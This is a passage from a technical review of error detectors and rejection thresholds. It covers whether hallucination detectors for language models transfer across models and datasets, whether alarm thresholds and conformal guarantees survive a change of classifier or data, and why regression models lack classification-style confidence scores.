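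They tested the detector on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, two models whose answers were not in its training data. For comparison, they trained a separate detector on each model's answers and also asked each model whether its answers were right. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Source of the confidence | Phi-3-mini, AUROC | Phi-3-mini, calibration error | Qwen3-32B, AUROC | Qwen3-32B, calibration error |
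|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model itself | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Detector trained on that model | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Detector trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The frozen detector beat the refitted one on Phi-3-mini and matched it on Qwen3-32B. This is strong evidence that a trained detector can work on an unfamiliar model. The Phi-3-mini result counts for more because only Phi-3-mini comes from a new model family. Five of the eight training models belong to the Qwen series, including a smaller Qwen3. At 95% confidence, success on the one new family tested is compatible with failure on up to 95% of families.

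The frozen detector also trained on more data, about 80,000 answers (eight per question) compared with about 10,000 for each refitted detector. When Xiao and colleagues trained the refitted detector for Llama3.1-8B until it stopped improving, its AUROC was still lower than the shared detector's (0.894 against 0.912). But extra passes over the same answers don't replace additional answers, so the advantage on Phi-3-mini may come from the amount of data. An operator would benefit either way, because answers from other models are easier to collect in advance.

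The test questions were new, but they came from MMLU, like the training questions. The detector did worse when Xiao and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Detector used on TriviaQA | AUROC | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.844 | 0.023 |
| Trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated | 0.896 | 0.844 | 0.031 |

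Accuracy here is the share of answers that the detector correctly labels as right or wrong. The ranking carried over, and only the confidence values were off. Xiao and colleagues corrected them by using 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, to fit a curve that converts the detector's confidence into the observed share of correct answers.

The figures for the detector trained on TriviaQA match those Xiao and colleagues give elsewhere for Llama3.1-8B, one of the eight training models. So this test seems to have used a new dataset but a model already seen in training. The harder case of a new model family on a new dataset remains open.

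### A detector that reads activations

ActMap, from *ActMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026), uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at every layer for every token. It condenses them into a grid of fixed size, with 12 statistics for each of 32 positions along the depth of the network and 128 blocks of coordinates. A small network with 2.4 million parameters then estimates whether the answer is correct from this grid, without using the text.

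The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain short factual questions, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CNN/DailyMail contains news articles to summarize.

| Training data | Test data | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and dataset | All 12 combinations | 0.825 |
| Same model, TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.837 |
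| Same model, both factual datasets | GSM8K | 0.617 |
| Same model, both factual datasets | CNN/DailyMail | 0.512 |
| Two other models, same dataset | The third model | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | 0.517 |

A detector worked well on the model it was trained on, even when it was trained on one set of factual questions and tested on another, NQ-Open. Training on NQ-Open itself would have given an AUROC of 0.868. On a new model, the detector was close to guessing. It failed even when it was trained on a smaller Qwen3 model and tested on Qwen3-32B. A detector trained on Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.868 there, so the larger model's activations clearly contained information about errors that the smaller model's detector could not use.

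On new models, the detector's mean calibration error was 0.337, so it kept producing confident values that had little to do with whether an answer was right. An operator without labelled answers from the new model would see nothing wrong. Dardini and Calegari warn of this silent failure and conclude that every new deployment needs its own labels.

Other detectors that read activations fail in the same way. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot study of three such detectors on Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. Each did well on the model that supplied its training data, but its AUROC fell close to 0.5 on the other two. A mismatch in size can't be the cause, because the three models have activations of the same length and the detectors could run on all of them without conversion.

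### Why text carries over and activations do not

A detector that has learned to recognize false statements in one model's text can apply what it learned to another model's text, because a false statement about Mount Everest is false whichever model wrote it, and the words mean the same thing. Activations don't have a shared meaning across models. For example, the 17th number in one model's activations might tend to be high when an answer is wrong, while the 17th number in another's might respond to punctuation.

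A detector trained on one network's activations can fail on another network with the same architecture, even if both networks give the same answers. Shuffling the order of a trained network's internal coordinates, and rearranging the connections to match, changes the order of its activations but not its answers or their probabilities. A detector trained on the original network would then read the wrong numbers. Ordinary training doesn't favour one order over another, so there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random values to end up with the same order.

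An experiment within one model fits this account. When Dardini and Calegari scrambled the coordinates before grouping them into blocks, ActMap's AUROC on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B fell from 0.886 to 0.713. Scrambling changed only the positions of the values, so the detector must depend heavily on where they appear.

Two further studies help to separate the effect of the kind of input from the effects of other differences between the detectors. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, also read activations, but always from the detector's own language model, which processes the question and another model's answer. They trained each detector on one model's answers to TriviaQA and then applied it to answers from other models.

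These detectors worked on answers from smaller and larger versions of Qwen3 and from a different family, Gemma 3. Each generally did best on its own model's answers, so some of what it learned was specific to that model. But the best detector for each model's answers was usually the one built on the largest network, Qwen3-32B. Activations can evidently support a detector that transfers, as long as the same network always produces them.

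The other study, *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026), describes a detector called GURI that reads the ten most probable next tokens at each step, along with the probabilities the language model assigns to them. Probabilities alone can't show whether the model is choosing between words that mean much the same thing, such as "big" and "huge", or between words that mean different things, such as "big" and "small", in which case it may be uncertain of the answer.

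GURI represents each token by a list of random numbers, which is the same whichever model proposed the token. Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on each of three models in turn and applied it to the other two, on three datasets. It beat LOS-Net, a detector that uses the probabilities but not the tokens, in 17 of the 18 transfers.

GURI's mean advantage over LOS-Net in AUROC was about 0.12 on new models and 0.07 on the models that the detectors were trained on. LOS-Net therefore seems to have lost about 0.05 more than GURI on new models. The random numbers have no meaning of their own, so they can help on a new model only because the same word always gets the same numbers.

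### Size, knowledge and training data

Besides taking a different input, Xiao and colleagues' detector is thousands of times larger than ActMap, can answer many of the questions itself, and was trained on more models. Each of these differences could explain why it transfers. The table compares the five studies.

| Study | What the detector takes from the new model | Models in training | Result on a new model |
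|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Text of the answer | 8 | As good as a refitted detector, or better |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Text of the answer | 1 | Works, usually less well than on its own model |
| Goldshtein and colleagues | Likely tokens and their probabilities | 1 | Better than probabilities alone in 17 of 18 transfers |
| Dardini and Calegari | Activations | 1 or 2 | Close to guessing |
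| *CHORD* | Activations | 1 | Close to guessing |

The number of training models can't be the main reason for the difference, because two of the detectors that transferred were trained on one model each. The size of the trained part also can't be the main reason. Mrykhin and Malykh keep the language model fixed and train only a simple classifier and a few vectors that they insert into the model's input. With five vectors on Qwen3-8B, they train about 25,000 numbers, a hundredth as many as ActMap. The choice of task doesn't explain the difference either, since ActMap, GURI and Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors were all tested on TriviaQA.

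The detector's knowledge matters a good deal more. Xiao and colleagues trained two large models to judge Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions. Llama3-70B itself reached an AUROC of 0.788, and Qwen2.5-72B, which scores higher on MMLU, reached 0.875. When they predicted from the question alone whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly, they scored almost the same, at 0.747 and 0.753. Qwen2.5-72B's advantage therefore seems to come from knowing more of the right answers. To that extent, the detector is checking answers against its own knowledge, and it will miss errors that it would have made itself.

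Xiao and colleagues also measured what each part of the input contributes, using Llama3.1-8B as the answering model.

| What the detector sees | Trained on Llama3.1-8B | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A detector that sees only the question reaches an AUROC of 0.781, presumably because the same questions are hard for many models. This information carries over to a new model, but it is the least dependable input, because the detector would still flag hard questions that a better model may get right. The full response adds 0.038 to the AUROC because its wording helps show whether it is correct. Removing the answering model's name from the version that sees the question and the letter lowers the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

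GURI is the best evidence that transfer doesn't require knowledge of the answers, because all it knows of them comes from training on one model's responses to one dataset. It could still have learned which topics produce wrong answers in that dataset, which would help on any model that tends to get the same topics wrong. When Goldshtein and colleagues kept the model and changed the dataset, GURI's lead over LOS-Net was only about 0.04.

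ActMap therefore most likely fails because each model's activations have their own coordinate system, while knowledge and shared difficulty explain much of the text-based detectors' performance. However, this comparison is across separate studies. A cleaner test would train the same small classifier twice on the same answers, once using activations from the model that wrote them and once using activations from a fixed model that reads them, and then apply both versions to a new model.

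### The same model on another dataset

A detector that reads activations may not carry over to a new dataset even when the model stays the same, as ActMap's results on mathematics and summaries show. Private coordinates may therefore not be the only obstacle. Several studies from 2026 examine transfer across datasets with probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations.

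In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested them on three other datasets. They then trained probes on several datasets at once and tested them on a dataset left out of training. The table shows AUROC for four of their eight models.

| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Other datasets, trained on TruthfulQA only | Other datasets, trained on several |
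|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Mistral-7B's value of 0.394 is worse than guessing. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, every probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below 0.5, while new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe were about 85 degrees apart, so they had almost nothing in common.

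A probe will use any feature that separates right from wrong answers in its training data, even one unrelated to errors elsewhere. Training on several datasets at once favours weights that work on all of them. This helped all five of the larger models but hardly helped the GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether size or instruction training (teaching a model to follow requests) made the difference, because their small models also lacked instruction training. The researchers supplied the answers themselves, so the results may not hold for answers that a model generates in use.

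The same study tested a few probes on models they were not trained on. A probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. A probe moved from GPT-2-Medium to GPT-2 scored 0.50, and probes moved between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B scored 0.44 to 0.48. More training data from one model would not obviously help, because the probe would still not be fitted to the new model's coordinates.

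Whether a probe still works on a new dataset also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) transferred probes between three sets of factual questions and measured how far their accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common outcome. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 18.9 percentage points on the original dataset and 15.2 on the others, about 81% as large. On Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the transferred probes were less accurate on average than the constant guess.

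Kazei suspects that Llama's later training is responsible, because its developers taught it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. The experiment tested only one model from each of three families, so it can't separate the effect of this training from other differences between the models. *CrossHallu* (2026) reports similarly uneven results across six models when detectors are moved between English and Arabic. A study of only one model could have reached either conclusion, depending on the model.

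Detectors that read text can still transfer poorly between datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on two of three datasets and tested them on the third. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, even though the answering model and the reading model stayed the same. Their datasets covered trivia, school mathematics and medical examinations, whereas Xiao and colleagues moved their detector between two sets of largely factual questions. ActMap shows the same pattern, with good results between two factual datasets and poor ones on mathematics. Similar tasks probably share more signs of error.

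### What to expect of an adjudicator

An adjudicator's inputs are more model-specific than text but less so than activations. Entropy, unlike the 17th activation, has the same definition for every classifier. But the same MSP, or the same disagreement with a checker, can accompany very different error rates on different classifiers, so a shared definition doesn't guarantee transfer.

Of the language-model detectors, LOS-Net is the most similar to an adjudicator that uses only output probabilities, and it seems to have lost more performance than GURI when the model changed. This is a reason to expect a frozen adjudicator to lose some of its ability to rank predictions, though probably less than ActMap lost, because the adjudicator's inputs measure the same things in each model. The size of the loss should depend on how similar the new classifier's errors are to those in the training data.

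Training on several datasets restored the performance of many of Cho and colleagues' probes, and Xiao and colleagues' detector learned from eight models. By analogy, an adjudicator should be more likely to transfer if it learns from many families of classifier and many datasets. Each of SPROUT's separate adjudicators has trained on fewer than ten kinds of classifier.

The analogy has limits, because the most successful detector relies on explanations in words, which ordinary classifiers don't provide. Another language model can judge these explanations using general knowledge. An image classifier outputs only a label, such as "stop" or "yield". A detector that compared this label with the photograph would need to recognize road signs itself, which would make it another checker. Tabular datasets have even less in common. Their raw features can be as specific to a dataset as activations are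 to a model, since the third column may hold packet sizes in one dataset and temperatures in another.

Outside language models, which learn from much the same text, different models may also be less likely to find the same inputs hard. In Zoppi and colleagues' network traffic data, for example, most of the inputs that were hard for a decision tree were easy for naive Bayes.

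## Whether an alarm threshold can be reused

A detector that ranks errors well on a new classifier still needs a threshold. An operator who reuses the old classifier's threshold assumes that a given score corresponds to the same risk of error on both classifiers and that both make errors about equally often. Either assumption can be wrong even if the detector's AUROC is the same on both.

### The same ranking with different results

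Suppose a detector accepts a two-class classifier's predictions when their MSP is at least 0.9. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the margin between the logits:

MSP = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A prediction with a margin of 1.2 has an MSP of 0.77, so the detector rejects it. Suppose a new classifier makes the same predictions with logits twice as large. The margin becomes 2.4 and the MSP 0.92, so the detector accepts the prediction. The predictions keep the same order, so the AUROC stays the same.

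On the old classifier, the cut-off of 0.9 accepted only predictions with a margin above about 2.2. On the new classifier, it accepts every prediction whose old margin was above 1.1. If the old probabilities were accurate, the newly accepted predictions are wrong between 10% and 25% of the time.

Precision also depends on how common errors are, as the road-sign example showed, and so does the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose a detector catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of correct predictions on each of three classifiers. For every 1,000 predictions, this gives:

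| Base classifier's error rate | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Detector precision | Error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 360 | 30 | 92% | 6.6% |

If an operator replaces the 20% classifier with the 2% one, the share of flagged predictions that are errors will fall from four in five to about one in four, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously. With the 40% classifier, precision improves, but an operator who promised an error rate of 3% would exceed it.

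### How thresholds fare on real models

A threshold usually works well on new data if the model and the data source stay the same. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a random half of the test data to set thresholds that would make language models abstain at a chosen rate. On the other half, the actual abstention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

Different models can need very different thresholds. *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network* (2022) reports cut-offs of 0.99 and 0.78 for a text classifier and an image classifier that were equally accurate. Their tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

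A change of task can be enough to make a threshold unreliable. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a list of options. They used the same labelled data and statistical procedure to set thresholds for MSP and for a trained combination of scores, aiming for at most 10% errors among accepted answers. On a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the two scores ranked errors almost equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.75. But in 27 tests on shifted data, MSP exceeded the 10% limit 15 times and the trained score 5 times.

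MSP accepted somewhat more answers, 43% compared with 38%, but Saeed and colleagues suspect a more basic problem, that a single MSP cut-off may not suit both their four-option tasks and their 77-option task. The trained score takes the number of options into account. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Correcting one model's overconfidence required a temperature of 1.33 for questions with three to five choices and 2.10 for those with eleven or more.

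Sometimes no threshold works. *VX-One* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors on types of attack missing from their training data. On one dataset, even with a threshold of 0.99, the classifier abstained only 17.8% of the time on average, because it confidently labelled most of the attacks as normal traffic. The paper concludes that such a model needs recalibration on relevant data rather than a stricter threshold.

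*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports an encouraging result. It reused a threshold when a model saw 6 frames of each video instead of 18. The error rate among accepted answers barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%, while coverage fell from 64% to 54%. But the model was the same, and the 9.3% is based on only 161 accepted answers, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%.

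### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, called selection with guaranteed risk, the classifier and its confidence score are fixed, and only the threshold is calibrated. The method tries a series of thresholds on labelled examples. For each one, it counts the accepted predictions, m, and the errors among them, k, and then solves this equation for b:

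Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. With δ at 0.05, the solution for b is a 95% confidence upper limit on the error rate. Because the method tests several thresholds, it divides δ among them, which raises each limit a little.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and set δ to 0.001. For a target error rate of 2%, the chosen threshold accepted 84.7% of a separate set of test images, with an error rate of 1.5%. The guarantee holds even with a poor uncertainty score, but the target is then hard to reach without rejecting many images.

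Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, gives a guarantee on average. Applied to a detector, it could limit the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. If a threshold lets through k errors in n labelled cases, the method uses the most permissive threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With 999 cases and a target of 3%, the detector may accept at most 29 errors. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next prediction is an accepted error.

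A guarantee that holds on average also averages over calibration samples, so the error rate can exceed the target for a particular sample. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the share of tissue that a model missed when outlining growths in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, this share averaged 9.9% against a target of 10%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits. An operator who calibrates once may prefer the other kind of guarantee, which holds for all but a small fraction δ of calibration samples.

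The basic method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted predictions can rise. For example, if a detector accepts 100 predictions with 2 errors and a stricter threshold removes one correct prediction, the rate rises from 2/100 to 2/99. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee can instead rest on stability, which roughly means that adding one case has little effect on the threshold the method chooses.

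### Why a new classifier voids the guarantee

These guarantees require the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. When cases are exchangeable, the next prediction is equally likely to take any place among the calibration cases, so their losses can be used to estimate its loss. The proof of conformal risk control uses exchangeability at this step.

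However, the loss depends on the classifier's answer and score as well as the image. If an operator replaces the classifier, the calibration losses come from the old model and future losses from the new one, so they are no longer exchangeable, even if the images still come from the same camera. In the doubled-logits example, the images and predictions stayed the same, but the detector accepted a different set of predictions.

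A threshold can also fail after the same model is retrained. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned language models on one task after another. Each model listed every answer that scored within a threshold, which the researchers had set so that 90% of lists would contain the right answer. In the worst case, for Llama-3 8B, the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61%. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its original level, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed most of the decline.

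Shihab and colleagues then used 200 labelled cases per task to set new thresholds. On their most varied sequence of tasks, this cut the loss from 33.1 to 1.8 percentage points, so the model's scores were still useful even though the old threshold no longer worked. A single new threshold for all tasks left a loss of 5.6 points, because it can be too strict for one task and too loose for another.

### When no threshold qualifies

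*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows how a weak score or too few labels can leave an operator with no certified threshold. The experiment tested five scores on one CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. Three were MSP, entropy, and the distance between an image's internal features and those typical of its predicted class. The other two were trained combinations, one of MSP and entropy and one of all three.

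For each score, Gogulapati fixed 21 candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. A threshold qualified if the upper limit on its error rate was no higher than the target. Five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set gave 315 rules, and with 95% confidence the limits had to hold for all of them at once. The table shows coverage on 10,000 test images for a target error rate of 5%.

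| Score | AUROC | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP and entropy | 0.924 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | Not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Distance | 0.822 | Not certified | Not certified | 62.0% |

If no threshold qualified, the detector rejected everything. Certifying a 5% error rate for one of 315 rules requires a threshold that accepts at least 171 calibration images without an error. A single threshold chosen in advance would need to accept only 59 without an error.

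With 250 labels, the entropy threshold accepted 178 images with no errors, which was barely enough to qualify. Distance was worse at isolating a group with so few errors. The 5,000 test predictions it ranked as most reliable included 48 errors, compared with 8 for entropy.

The certified thresholds were conservative. With 1,000 labels, the entropy threshold had an observed error rate of 2.05%, well below the 5% target. ShiftGuard was tested only on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and with one trained network, so it provides no evidence about how the thresholds perform under distribution shift or with other classifiers.

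Saeed and colleagues had the same shortage of evidence. At a target of 5%, they usually couldn't certify any threshold from familiar data alone. The detector then accepted nothing, so it never exceeded the target. A report of zero violations therefore means little unless it also gives the coverage.

### Guarantees under distribution shift

A guarantee can also fail if the classifier stays the same but the data change. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated six groups of data with different error rates and scores. The guarantee allowed certified thresholds to exceed their targets in up to 10% of trials. When Zhou and Wang mixed all the groups before calibration, this happened in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it happened in 9% to 30% of trials, depending on the target and the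 type of bound.

They found a similar pattern with a detector of AI-generated images, where the groups were seven image generators. They calibrated the threshold on four generators and tested it on the other three, with a target error rate of 20% among accepted images. The threshold always met the target when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always missed it when the test included all three. A guarantee for a mixture of groups may not hold for the hardest ones, and a threshold calibrated on pooled predictions from several classifiers would have the same weakness.

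Zhou and Wang also tried the strictest threshold that any calibration group required. In the simulation with a 10% target, this cut failures from 27% to 1% of trials, mainly because the detector accepted almost nothing. Coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

When only the mix of inputs changes, an operator can sometimes correct the threshold. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that sort customer requests, with a target error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. When the share of requests that fitted none of the known categories rose to 30%, the error rate with the old thresholds was 24.7%. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix reduced it to 6.5%, at a coverage of 45.5%.

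Reweighting can't help if the inputs look the same but the classifier's chance of being right on them has changed. In that case, Priye and colleagues needed fresh labels. After a small change, the new labels restored the target but roughly halved coverage. After a larger change, no threshold met the target. A new classifier can cause the same problem even if the inputs haven't changed, because it makes errors on different inputs.

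Detecting a distribution shift doesn't show whether a threshold still works. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020. The thresholds should have produced lists that contained the right answer 90% of the time. How often they did fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests detected a shift on all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to the size of the drop.

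Lee found that a model's reliance on a single feature was a better warning sign. Across 16 tasks, the rank correlation between this reliance and the size of the drop was 0.85 for one kind of boosted decision trees. On the eight supply-chain tasks, the correlation was much weaker for random forests and neural networks, so the warning sign may not transfer to other kinds of model.

### Checking a new classifier

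The safest course is to test the threshold on the new classifier's own predictions. This takes four steps.

1. Collect fresh labelled cases from the data that the classifier will meet in use, excluding anything used to train the classifier or the detector. Divide them at random into a tuning set and a test set.
2. Compare the ranking. Run the new classifier and the detector on the tuning set, calculate the AUROC and compare it with the old classifier's. It is also worth checking whether plain MSP does as well.
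3. Reset the threshold on the tuning set to meet the target error rate with some room to spare, and note the coverage.
4. Fix the threshold, apply it to the test set, and count the accepted predictions and the errors among them.

The comparison in the second step needs enough errors to be informative. A sample of 1,000 cases with a 5% error rate contains about 50 errors, and an AUROC of 0.85 then has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.07. With a 1% error rate, the sample contains only about 10 errors and the interval is about ±0.15. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, resetting the threshold won't help, and the detector needs refitting.

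The last step needs separate cases because the threshold that looks best on the tuning set may look best partly by luck. Zhou and Wang tested the common practice of choosing a threshold that meets the target error rate on the calibration cases, with no allowance for chance. In simulations with 200 calibration cases and a 5% target, the error rate on new data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, even without distribution shift.

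To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted predictions are wrong, the test set must contain about 300 accepted cases without an error. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in m accepted cases would be 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 299. If the test does find errors, it needs more cases:

| Errors among accepted cases | Accepted cases needed for a 1% limit |
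|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Only accepted cases count towards these totals, so a detector with 85% coverage needs about 350 labelled cases to yield 299 accepted ones. The cases must also be independent, so 300 frames from one video would not qualify.

A good detector can easily fail such a small test. If its true error rate among accepted predictions is 0.5%, the chance of no errors in 299 cases is only 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. Priye and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of passing requires 179 accepted cases when the target error rate is 10% and the true rate is 5%. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 cases per group, or 13,407 if the true rate is 9%.

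An operator whose detector fails shouldn't adjust the threshold and try again on the same test set. Even with new test cases, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Allowing for two attempts raises the number of error-free cases required from 299 to 368, and allowing for 315 attempts, as in ShiftGuard, raises it to 871.

The operator can run the final test on the old threshold without a tuning set, because they fixed the threshold before seeing any of the new cases. If 299 accepted cases contain no errors, that is as good evidence for the old threshold as for a new one. An operator can reuse a threshold that passes this test, but should also check recall and coverage. The old threshold might pass even though it misses most of a very accurate classifier's errors or rejects far more predictions than necessary.

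Passing the test doesn't show whether the threshold will still work if the data later change. Labels often arrive late, so *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor, D3M, that works without them. D3M randomly varies the classifier's last layer and measures how often each varied version disagrees with the original classifier. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement rate exceeds nearly all those recorded on familiar data. This alarm threshold is also calibrated on one classifier, so an operator who installs a new classifier has to reset it too.

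## Why classification scores do not carry over to regression

An operator can usually compute the same scores after attaching a detector to a new classifier. But an ordinary regression model, or regressor, outputs only a number, such as a journey time in minutes, without the class probabilities that MSP and entropy require. Whether that number is enough depends on what information about an input the best rejection rule uses.

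### The variance rule

Chow's rule, which rejects a prediction when the probability of its class is too low, treats all errors as equally serious. In regression, a small error usually matters less than a large one. Squared loss, the most common way to express this, penalizes a 2-minute error four times as much as a 1-minute error.

Outcomes can differ even when the inputs are the same, because two journeys on the same route at the same hour rarely take equally long. Let f(x) be the average outcome for input x, and let the conditional variance σ²(x) be the average squared distance of the outcomes from f(x). If the regressor predicts ŷ, the expected cost of answering is

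E[(Y − ŷ)² | x] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − ŷ)²

The best prediction is f(x), which makes the last term zero and leaves only the variance. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, proved that the best rule therefore rejects an input when

σ²(x) > λ

where λ is the cost of rejecting. If rejecting costs as much as a miss of 5 minutes, λ is 25, and the rule rejects every journey whose standard deviation exceeds 5 minutes. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, extended the result to rejection costs that differ from input to input. For a regressor that doesn't predict f(x) exactly, the squared gap between f(x) and ŷ counts towards the cost as well.

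Two-class problems show why uncertainty is easier to get from a classifier than from a regressor. If the outcome is 1 for "late" and 0 for "on time", its average is the probability p of being late, and its variance is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.24 when p is 0.6. One number therefore determines both the prediction and its uncertainty, and Denis and colleagues point out that a threshold on the variance is equivalent to a threshold on the probability. With more classes, a classifier's probabilities still describe the whole distribution of outcomes, whereas an ordinary regressor predicts only the average.

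Training reinforces the difference between classifiers and regressors. The usual loss for classifiers is lowest, on average, when the model outputs the true probability of every class. Squared loss is lowest, on average, when the model outputs the mean outcome, however widely outcomes vary around it, so it does not train the regressor to estimate the variance.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) concludes that there is no direct way to extract an uncertainty score from an existing regressor that predicts only the average. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) also finds no clear counterpart in regression to a confidence score "unless the model explicitly outputs probabilities".

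### Two journeys of 50 minutes

Suppose a regressor predicts 50 minutes for both a train journey and a car journey. Both predictions equal the true average times, but the standard deviation is 1 minute for the train and 10 minutes for the car. The operator counts a prediction as wrong if it is off by more than 5 minutes.

If the times follow normal distributions, the train prediction is wrong only if the journey time falls more than 5 standard deviations from the average. The chance of that is about 0.6 in a million. For the car, 5 minutes is half a standard deviation, so the prediction is wrong about 62% of the time.

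The regressor outputs 50 for both journeys, so any score computed from the output alone must be the same for both, and no threshold on that score can accept one and reject the other. A classifier can also predict "stop" for two different photographs, but its probabilities of 0.96 and 0.55 show how much the two cases differ.

Some kinds of outcome are an exception because their average determines their variance, which is not true of journey times. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as calls arriving independently at a steady rate, the variance equals the average, so a prediction of 50 calls implies a standard deviation of about 7.

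The regressor does not output the variance, but an operator may still be able to estimate it. Denis and colleagues train a second regression model on the squared errors of the first. If similar train journeys have squared errors averaging 1 and similar car journeys have squared errors averaging 100, the second model can learn this difference from the inputs. However, it needs labelled examples, and it learns the errors of only one regressor.

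Monitoring code published by the software company Seldon shows the same difference. Its function for classifiers computes entropy from a single set of class probabilities. Its function for regressors needs either an ensemble (several models that predict the same target) or, by default, 25 runs of one network with random parts switched off. It returns the standard deviation of the predictions, which measures how much they vary rather than how much the journey times vary.

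### What counts as wrong

Once an operator has set a tolerance ε, every prediction is either right or wrong, as in classification. If all wrong predictions cost the same, the best score is the chance of exceeding the tolerance:

r(x) = P(|Y − ŷ| > ε | x)

This is Chow's rule again, but computing it requires the distribution of outcomes around the prediction. The choice of tolerance also changes how common errors are:

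| Tolerance | Chance of error, train | Chance of error, car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 32% | 92% |
| 5 minutes | Less than 0.0001% | 62% |
| 10 minutes | Practically 0 | 32% |
| 20 minutes | Practically 0 | 4.6% |

In classification, the labels usually determine what counts as an error, whereas in regression the operator has to choose an error tolerance. Detector precision depends on how common errors are, so an operator can change a detector's precision by choosing another tolerance.

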